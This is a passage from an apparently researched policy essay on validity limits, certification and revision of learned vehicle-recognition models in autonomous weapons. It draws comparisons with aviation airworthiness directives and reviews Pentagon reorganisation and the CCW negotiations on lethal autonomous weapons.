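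Aviation has no counterpart to the waiver of the senior review. A special flight permit lets one aircraft depart from stated requirements under stated conditions. The waiver removes a check on the whole weapon, and the directive doesn't require the official who grants it to write limits to compensate.

### Project Agincourt

The directive assumes that separate parts of the Pentagon develop, test and use a weapon. In a memorandum of 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, created Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. This reorganisation could bring development, testing and use closer together. According to the National Law Review, the office that manages unmanned systems will probably handle technology development and developmental testing. A joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment,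 and the individual services would still pay for most purchases.

The task force that deploys a weapon would then also judge whether it works in realistic conditions. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would go further and establish by law a similar command with its own budget line and operational test authority. Only the Senate's version includes this provision, and Congress may not adopt it.

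*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November from the project's two leaders, who report directly to Hegseth. They plan to discuss the command's authorities with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent lists settles who would approve a weapon's limits.

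There is a reasonable case for putting testers and users together. Operators know which conditions matter in the field, and the TALOS helicopter's trials with Marines exposed faults that its developmental flights had missed. A force also has good reason to reject a weapon that doesn't work, but that incentive is stronger for some errors than for others. A unit suffers directly when a recogniser misses a tank, while a false report may harm strangers on a bus, and a command with a fielding deadline might accept too many false reports.

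The Pentagon's office for operational testing, which Congress created in 1983, already provides a formal outside check, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size. If the new command tests its own weapons, this office may be the only Pentagon body outside the command that examines operational test results.

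Army guidance of 1 October, which the National Law Review also describes, calls for faster fielding of autonomous weapons and target-acquisition systems by fiscal year 2028, which leaves at most two northern winters for trials in snow. A drafter could meet the deadline by fielding a recogniser for bare soil only and adding snow later, but someone needs the authority to insist on that.

### Certification or control

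Many diplomats and campaigners who want limits on autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person understands and can direct each use of force. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019) that people under pressure are often poor at identifying targets, so keeping a person in control doesn't ensure a good decision. She proposed that people instead certify beforehand that a weapon performs well enough at its task.

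The *Vincennes* disaster supports her premise, since a trained crew was in control of the ship. A validity limit also fits her approach, because it records what people have certified and where that certification ends.

Supporters of human control can reply that a certificate covers kinds of situation, while the lawfulness of an attack depends on the particular situation. Testers can measure how often the recogniser confuses a bus with a tank at 2 km, but they can't certify that a tank's crew isn't climbing out to surrender or that a school hasn't moved into the building beside it. Even the limits page relies on a person to notice that grass has replaced bare soil. For a weapon used among civilians, certification is therefore better as a condition for human control than as a replacement for it. The case for certification alone is stronger for a ship's defence against missiles at sea, where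 a person may have only three seconds to respond and little to add to the decision.

Peter Spayne and colleagues at Cranfield University concluded that the Royal Navy's existing assurance process doesn't fit weapons that select their own targets. The Navy makes one finding that equipment is "safe to operate" and another that people can "operate safely". For a handgun, maintenance records support the first and a sailor's training supports the second. A weapon that selects its own targets takes over part of what the sailor was trained to do, so neither finding covers that part. The researchers proposed a combined finding that the weapon is "operating itself safely".

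The gap is real, but a combined finding could make it harder to see who is responsible for what. Suppose the recogniser works only over bare soil and the operator must recognise bare soil. Stating the equipment's limit separately from the operator's task makes clear what testers should measure and what trainers should teach. Spayne's objection is stronger when no operator is watching, because there is then nobody to train.

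Costello and colleagues took the opposite approach with TALOS, relying on the Navy's existing flight-clearance process and its senior officers. One practical advantage is that the offices, signatures and test ranges already exist. But officers can infer a lot about a human pilot from a few check flights because they know how people learn and what mistakes they tend to make. They have no comparable experience with a learned model, which can handle 200 vehicles correctly and then fail on one that looks no harder. Adapting airworthiness would work better if armed forces kept its signatures and independence but replaced the check flights with much larger trials.

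### The UN texts

International negotiators have been working on related limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met in Geneva to agree by consensus on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, lists four things states should restrict to keep a weapon's effects under control: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. A commander might, for example, allow it to attack only tanks, at most three times, within one hour and inside a square 5 km across.

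These four limits apply to the mission, not to the conditions in which a model works. They cap the damage, since the weapon in the example can attack at most three wrong vehicles. But a commander could obey all four and still send the recogniser over snow, where it mistook 8% of non-targets for targets. A weapon would need both mission limits and validity limits, and the mission limits would matter most when a validity limit turned out to be wrong.

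Other parts of the December draft come closer to validity limits. Under them, states would test weapons with realistic simulations, make sure operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and review changes that significantly affect how it selects targets. States should also make sure a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters, including through learning during use, without human intervention.

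The December draft didn't mention predictability or reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) refers to a paragraph in the July 2026 draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urges states to keep it.

In the final session, Russia's delegate objected that nobody had explained what concepts such as predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Pakistan's delegate replied that commanders can't anticipate a weapon's effects unless its behaviour is predictable, and that their predictions are of little use unless it behaves consistently. He added that without traceability and explainability,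 investigators can't establish afterwards who was accountable.

Russia's objection that "reliable" is vague has some merit, but it is a better argument for defining the word than for deleting it. "Reliable" could mean a 3% error rate or a 0.1% one, in good weather or in all weather. Engineers routinely define reliability by stating the task, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate, as the testers did for the recogniser.

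Three of the four ideas were apparently still in the draft on 3 September, the day before the report's adoption. In another transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) series, Chile's delegate regrets that explainability had not survived alongside "predictable, reliable and traceable". According to Human Rights Watch, the final report contains none of the four. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but doesn't say who insisted on deleting these terms.

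Statements from the following week are consistent with that account. In United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but did not mention predictability or reliability. The exact wording should be in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

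| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Removed after appearing in the July draft, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | References to design and development removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
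| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |

Human Rights Watch doesn't list the four mission limits among the deletions. If the references to design and development have been deleted, that would matter more to someone drafting validity limits, because testers set validity limits before anyone uses the weapon.

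The adopted text also describes which weapons it covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the adoption that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A weapon may fall outside the description if it attacks only a particular enemy formation that people have picked out, but it is covered if people give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which objects belong. A targeting model that controls a weapon makes that classification, so the weapon is covered. A recogniser that only marks vehicles for an analyst wouldn't be.

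### Binding rules or existing law

None of this text is binding yet. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that their references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards.

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These objects rarely change status, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus by the afternoon. The restriction would be especially useful for targeting models, because testers can measure how well software recognises a tank but not how well it recognises a bus that has temporarily become a military objective.

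A treaty on these limits would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical can carry different software, and a government could replace it overnight. The states that build most of the weapons might also refuse to join. A treaty could reduce the verification problem by requiring each state to set its own limits, keep records and investigate breaches, without fixing the values itself. Civil aviation works in roughly this way under the Chicago Convention. Each country certifies the aircraft on its own register, and others accept the certificates if they meet common minimum standards. But that system also depends on foreign authorities being able to see what they are accepting, and armed forces are unlikely to show each other their error rates.

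The United States objected to several paragraphs on legal grounds. Its delegate argued that some misstated the law and that a proposed ban on weapons whose effects commanders can't anticipate and limit would duplicate existing prohibitions. Russia's delegate went further and said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that each state should choose its own methods of control, and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war.

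Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Aviation has a similar general rule, section 91.13, against careless or reckless flying, but regulators still give pilots a maximum speed. A captain can't infer from a ban on carelessness that 360 knots is too fast for an A320. Nor can an operator who must distinguish tanks from buses work out from that duty alone when to stop trusting a recogniser, for example at 2,800 metres. Russia could answer that states are already free to set such limits themselves. That is true, and an army could do so now, but a binding rule would matter for the states that choose not to.

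By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties (70), according to Human Rights Watch. At the review conference in November, the parties chose the word "develop" for the new mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia had opposed a binding agreement.

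The parties gave the experts two years, until late 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding protocol immediately, and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. A binding protocol remains possible, but the convention works by consensus, so a single determined opponent could block one in 2028.

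## Revising the limits when the design or the conditions change

A limits page may need revision after an official signs it. Engineers may discover a fault that the tests missed, the surroundings may change, or a new software version may behave differently from the old one. Civil aviation deals with such problems through airworthiness directives, which are legally binding orders from an aviation authority to correct an unsafe condition. Some directives change the limitations in the flight manual, as the icing directives did after Roselawn. Before issuing a directive, the FAA must find that the unsafe condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

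### A limit while engineers work on a fix

Pilots can heat the engine inlets on the Boeing 737 MAX to keep ice off them. In June 2023, the FAA received a report that flight tests and analysis had shown an inlet could overheat and break away if a crew left the heat on for more than five minutes in dry air, at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed. Debris could then damage the fuselage, wing or tail. Nobody had reported such a failure in service.

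The FAA signed a directive on 31 July, published it on 10 August and made it effective on 25 August. Airlines then had 15 days to add the new limit to the flight manual, either by inserting a copy of a figure from the directive or by other means. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) puts the cost at one hour's work, or $85, for each of 402 American aircraft. The public could comment until 25 September, but the FAA put the limit into force before then because it considered the risk too serious to wait.

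The danger depended on altitude, temperature and engine speed, but pilots didn't have to work out the combination. Airlines had to tell them not to use the anti-ice system unless they were in icing conditions or expected them, according to Aviation A2Z's *Boeing 737 Max 7 and 10 Enter Final Certification Stages* (2026). This rule forbids some harmless uses, but it relies on conditions that pilots already know how to recognise. Its weakness is that crews have to remember to switch the system off when they leave a cloud.

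Airlines had been allowed to dispatch a MAX with an anti-ice valve locked open, which would have left pilots unable to obey the limit. The FAA's directive also stopped this until engineers had analysed the risk.

The FAA described the limit as an interim action, but a certified fix took three years. In November 2023, Boeing asked for an exemption that would have let the smaller MAX 7 enter service with the original system, calling a failure "extremely improbable". FlightGlobal reported that Boeing withdrew the request two months later. According to The Air Current, Boeing's preferred redesign then created another safety problem, and the engineers had to start again. The FAA certified the MAX 7, with a redesigned system, on 3 August 2026.

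Boeing still has to modify the MAX 8s and 9s already in service, and doing so won't end the limit automatically. The FAA must also issue another rule or approve an alternative way to comply. Anyone drafting a temporary limit for a targeting model should expect similar delays, since a developer has less reason to hurry if users can work around the fault. The drafter could at least specify in the entry who must produce the fix and when the authority will review progress.

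### When the surroundings change

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz off the ground. When American phone companies prepared to use 3.7 to 3.98 GHz for 5G, the FAA determined that altimeters could not be relied on if the new signals interfered with them. The aircraft had not changed, but the evidence behind their approvals no longer covered the conditions they flew in.

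In December 2021, the FAA ordered a new flight manual limitation for all transport and commuter aircraft with radio altimeters. It prohibited certain operations that need altimeter data, including some landings, wherever official notices to pilots identified 5G interference. Because the notices listed the affected places, a new phone mast required a new notice but no change to the permanent rule in the manual.

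In May 2023, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023) replaced that order because the agency had decided more limits were needed. On some aircraft, the interference could also affect flight controls that use altimeter data, in any weather. The FAA (2023) had proposed to bar these aircraft from landing in the contiguous United States from the end of June unless they had an altimeter that tolerated the signals. Aircraft with tolerant altimeters could still use airports where the interference had been reduced.

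US airlines finished upgrading their altimeters by September 2023, according to Airways, but conditions changed again in July 2026, when US regulators made more frequencies available to phone companies, this time in the band directly below the altimeters' own. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* therefore requires all radio altimeters to withstand signals from neighbouring bands. Airlines have until 30 December 2030 to comply, and most other operators until 31 October 2034, according to AAAE's *Regulatory Alert*.

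The vehicle recogniser's page could use the same arrangement, with an entry like "Do not use in any area listed in the current notice". If a new type of farm machine appeared in one province and the recogniser mistook it for a tank, the authority could add the province to the list that day. Areas with decoys would be harder to list, because an enemy doesn't report where it has put them the way phone companies can report the locations of their masts to a regulator.

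### Going back to earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital. Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that Airbus's analysis found that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The suspected component was version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the wings and tail.

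EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), issued on 28 November, gave airlines until the end of the next day to return the computer in each affected aircraft to an earlier standard, L103+, by replacing or modifying it. For many aircraft, this meant loading the earlier software. An aircraft that missed the deadline could not carry passengers until the work was done, though it could make up to three flights without them to reach a place where mechanics could do it. The action covered more than 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each.

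EASA didn't introduce an interim operating limit, and it is hard to see what limit would have helped, since pilots can't see solar radiation or stop in mid-air if it increases. The quick repair depended on having an earlier software version that was already approved. An army could prepare for the same problem by keeping the recogniser's previous version and the limits page that applied to it. Without that page, units that returned to the old software would still be following the new software's limits.

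Updating the documents took longer than the repair. EASA skipped full consultation in November, then consulted on a revised directive in April 2026 and issued it on 8 July. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) defines the affected computers more precisely, allows some other replacements, and gives airlines seven days from 22 July to amend the flight manuals of the aircraft concerned.

### Configuration control

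An airline can obey such an order only if it knows which aircraft have L104. Configuration control means recording which parts and software each aircraft contains and approving changes before anyone makes them. EASA's July directive lists two part numbers for the affected computer and two for L103+, so a mechanic can compare the number on the computer with the list.

The unsafe condition depended on the aircraft's configuration as well as the computer. The repair applied to aircraft that had L104 in certain configurations, and EASA also prohibited airlines from modifying any other A320 into one of those configurations. A part can therefore be acceptable on one aircraft and unacceptable on another of the same type.

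US rules class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. If a modification changes the limits, a flight manual supplement gives the new ones. But the company that wrote the supplement may have tested its modification alone, so somebody must check whether it is compatible with any other modifications on the aircraft. The recogniser could have the same problem if one contractor fitted a new lens and another a faster processor.

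A configuration record for the recogniser would need to identify the camera, lens and processor, the program that prepares the images, and the score above which the software reports a target. Changing that score changes both error rates without altering the model. The record should also contain a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its millions of numbers. If any of them changes, the code will almost certainly change too, so an inspector can detect an unapproved version.

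### What counts as a design change in a targeting model

A fingerprint shows that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) quotes the current US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires a new senior review if a variant's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures fall substantially outside what officials approved. The list is sensible, but "substantially" leaves a lot to judgment. If the weapon's use stays the same, the error requirement and the hazard analysis still apply, but the test results may not.

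| Change | Results that may carry over | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Recordings from earlier trials, if the developers haven't used them | Every error rate, by running the recordings through the new version |
| New target class | The same recordings | Error rates for all classes, plus trials with the new type and its lookalikes |
| New sensor | The test plan, but few of the recordings | Field trials in every permitted condition |
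| Compression | Error rates, if the two versions almost always agree | A comparison of the versions on the weapon's own processor |

Retraining can change every parameter in the model, so testers can't assume that any of the old error rates still hold. To test the new model in snow, though, they can run it on images they already recorded in a snowy field instead of finding one again. This is an advantage over aircraft, which need new flights to test a new wing.

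Testers should compare the old and new versions image by image. In a hypothetical case, the old version gets 100 of 5,000 images wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong, but 60 of those 90 are images the old version got right. If most of those 60 show vehicles at dusk, the limits page needs a new entry.

Recordings lose their value as evidence if developers train on them or choose among versions by their scores. Suppose a version passes if it makes no more than three errors in 300 trials. A version whose true error rate is 3% has a 2% chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as a third. Someone outside the development team therefore has to hold the recordings and limit the number of attempts.

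**A new target class** affects the old ones, because the classifier's shares have to add up to 100%. The picture of a tank in the earlier example had raw scores of 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus, which gave "tank" a share of 97.6%. If developers add "self-propelled gun" and the picture scores 5.5 for it, the share for "tank" drops to

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹ + e⁵·⁵) = 61.3%

A monitor that withholds labels below 90% would now withhold this one. The software would miss a tank it used to report, even though the three original scores hadn't changed.

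A new sensor is the most expensive change, because images from the old camera don't show what the new one would have recorded. Changing only the radar frequency reduced the accuracy of SARATR-X, the radar recogniser described earlier, by about seven percentage points. A longer lens may make a vehicle at 5 km cover as many pixels as it used to at 2.5 km, but there is twice as much haze in the way. Testers can reuse their plan and test sites, but they need new images.

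**Compression** usually means storing each of the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Most labels stay the same, but images that were close to a threshold may cross it. Here testers can use a simple inequality:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of images on which the versions disagree

If the versions disagree on 40 of 20,000 images, compression has added at most 0.2 percentage points to the error rate on those images. Counting disagreements doesn't require labeled images, so testers can use large amounts of ordinary footage. They should count separately for each permitted condition, because all 40 disagreements could come from the longest range.

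### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of systems that detect and stop drones. Officials should give interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. The armed services may not repeat a system's weapons safety review for an identical configuration and "use case" unless a material change has created a new risk, according to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reposted. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need.

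Officials must also use relevant approvals and test results from other services and agencies, ExecutiveGov reports. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an authority doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. A corrected copy dated 5 November mainly changed which lawyers handle completed reviews, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). It tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

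There is a good case for this speed. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and soldiers waiting for an approval have no protection from them. A second review of an identical system for an identical use probably won't find much. Time-limited approvals also resemble aviation's special flight permits, and an interim approval to use the recogniser only over bare soil would be a validity limit with an expiry date.

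Slow approval can also keep known faults in service. In their opinion essay *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) pointed out that aviation developers plan to freeze a learned system before certification and must certify it again after any change. Recertification often takes years and costs millions of dollars, so developers put off even updates that would improve the aircraft. Rivera and Dietrich also argued that autonomous software, once corrected, won't make the same mistake twice. That is less certain for a learned model, because retraining it on a new disguise can make it worse at something it used to do well.

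The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems, and its rule on repeated reviews would work poorly if the Pentagon extended it to learned targeting models. The rule assumes that officials can tell whether a change creates a new risk before they review it. An engineer can often tell this about a stronger bracket from the drawings, but the only way to tell with a retrained model is to test it, and a developer who considers the retraining routine may see no reason to run the test.

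The rule also doesn't fit a change like 5G, where the equipment stays the same and its surroundings change. A unit that moves the recogniser from a desert to a snowfield has the same system in the same configuration. The announcement doesn't define "use case", so whether the move counts as a new one depends on how narrowly someone reads the term. Sharing test results between services carries a similar risk, because one service could use another's report from Arizona to approve the system for Alaska.

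The incentives also favor approval. An official who refuses a request must explain the decision in writing and have it recorded as a risk, but the announcement mentions no similar explanation for an approval. That may be a reasonable way to overcome excessive caution about a net that catches drones, but officials should have to sign for both approvals and refusals of software that might mistake a bus for a tank.

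An army could treat every retrained version as a material change until testers have run it on the recorded images, and still release updates nearly as quickly. A model that takes a tenth of a second per image can process 5,000 images in less than ten minutes. Collecting new images takes longer when the sensor or the surroundings change, but a new review is also most likely to find a problem then.

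### An enemy who adapts

An enemy may adapt as soon as it notices which vehicles get hit, whereas ice and gusts don't change in response to a flight manual. In 2022, Ukrainian forces built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them.

Decoys can make a recogniser's reports much less reliable even when its operator stays within every written limit. In the earlier example, 500 civilian vehicles and 10 tanks produced 24 reports in a day, nine of them correct. Suppose the enemy sets out 40 dummy tanks and the recogniser reports 80% of them as tanks. That adds 32 false reports, so only nine of 56 are correct. The range, ground cover and camera angle are all still within limits, but the recogniser reports 47 of 540 non-targets, or 8.7%, nearly three times the 3% that the testers allowed.

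An enemy can also look for images that exploit weaknesses in the model, such as a painted pattern that changes the label the model gives an object. Kwik points out that the attacker has the easier task, since it needs only one weakness that the defender doesn't know about and so can't block. Training the model on altered images makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

### Who may see the limits

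Publishing an A320's maximum speed does no harm, but the recogniser's limitations page would be useful to an enemy. A tank crew that knew the software was approved only over bare soil could park on grass and expect either no search or an unreliable one.

Keeping the page secret would give the weapon some protection, but the enemy might still capture a copy or work out the limits by watching where the drones fly. Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy will learn how their system works, so they rely on a secret key that they can replace if it leaks. Secrecy protects a targeting model less well, because its developers can't fix its weak points as quickly.

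Secrecy also makes the limits harder to obey. An operator who lacks the right clearance, or who belongs to an allied army, can't stay within limits that nobody has shown them. A maintenance crew might fit the wrong lens for the same reason. Operators therefore need the limits themselves, even though some copies will leak.

Operators don't need the reasons for the limits, so the error-rate table could go only to planners, testers and the approving authority. The wording of the limits can also reveal weaknesses. "Do not use over snow" suggests that the software failed there, while "Use only over bare soil" doesn't show whether it failed over snow or nobody tested it there. A maximum range of 2,800 metres doesn't show whether errors rise at 3,000 metres or at 6,000.

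Building the range limit into the software wouldn't keep it secret either, because an enemy who captured a working drone could find the limit by experiment.

### Expiry dates

A limit based on last summer's trials does not cover disguises the enemy has invented since. One remedy is to give the limit an expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it until testers have renewed it. The navigation data in an airliner's computer already has an expiry date, with each edition lasting 28 days.

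The best interval between tests depends on how fast the enemy changes and how much work a retest takes. If a new disguise is equally likely to appear on any day, it will be in use for half the interval, on average, before the next test can reveal it. That is 15 days for a monthly test and three months for a six-monthly one. But the 4,784 trials in the narrow test plan would take about ten days, so monthly retests would keep the testers busy a third of the time. They would also need samples of the enemy's latest disguises, which they might not have.

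A full retest each time is probably unnecessary. Testers could run a small check every month, using recent pictures from the front, and repeat the full programme only if the check goes badly or intelligence reports a new kind of decoy. A small check can reveal a large rise in errors but would probably miss a small one, so it is still useful to set a date for the next full test.

The drafter must also decide what happens when a limit expires during a battle. If the whole system shuts down, commanders will demand extensions and get used to receiving them. A better rule might let analysts keep using the recogniser as a search aid but prohibit any weapon use based on its reports. The unit would lose some capability, so its headquarters would have a reason to arrange the retest.

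### Reviews that continue in service

Kwik, a legal researcher, proposes extending this approach to the legal review of weapons. States party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must assess whether a new weapon would break international law. Many review a weapon once before adopting it, or in stages during development. Some repeat the review after a modification.

A review triggered only by modifications misses faults that were there from the start. In Kwik's hypothetical case, a pattern in the region's traditional clothing causes drone software to mistake civilians for targets, but only from a certain angle. Several platoons report such incidents over a month. Neither the software nor the region has changed, so nothing triggers a new review, even though people now know more about the software. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation".

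Under an iterative review, the first legal approval would be provisional. Officials would keep collecting data after the weapon entered service, revise the approval as they learned more, and impose new restrictions immediately. In the clothing case, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear such patterns. Such a ban would resemble an airworthiness directive, but it would be based on a legal finding instead of an engineering one.

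Kwik expects a formal review to take longer than the month in which those civilians died, so commanders would also have to monitor results and share them with each other. Suppose a system should be wrong in 1% of its reports, and each of ten platoons receives 50 reports. A platoon that sees two mistakes has little reason for alarm, because a system working as expected would produce two or more about 9% of the time. But if all ten platoons see two, there are 20 mistakes in 500 reports instead of the expected five. The chance of that is less than one in a million if the system is working as expected, but only someone who combines the platoons' results will notice.

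The main practical obstacle is poor data. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American forces devote too few resources to investigating the effects of their attacks and often collect incomplete information. Most assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose and include little about civilians. If a unit never learns that it hit a bus, it will record the result as correct, and the measured error rate will be too low. Continuous monitoring would also be expensive, especially for smaller states, and Kwik presents it as good practice rather than an existing legal requirement.

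Provisional approval also raises a moral objection, because it accepts that some faults will be discovered only when they kill someone. Kwik answers that no amount of testing can find every fault beforehand, and that armies can at least prevent the same accident from happening again. That is a fair reply for faults that testers had no realistic way to find, but it doesn't excuse fielding a weapon early and relying on deaths to reveal faults that more testing would have found. The 737 MAX limit came from flight tests and analysis years after the aircraft entered service, before any inlet had failed on a passenger flight. An army that adopts iterative review could likewise keep testing a weapon after fielding it, so that some revisions come from tests rather than accidents.
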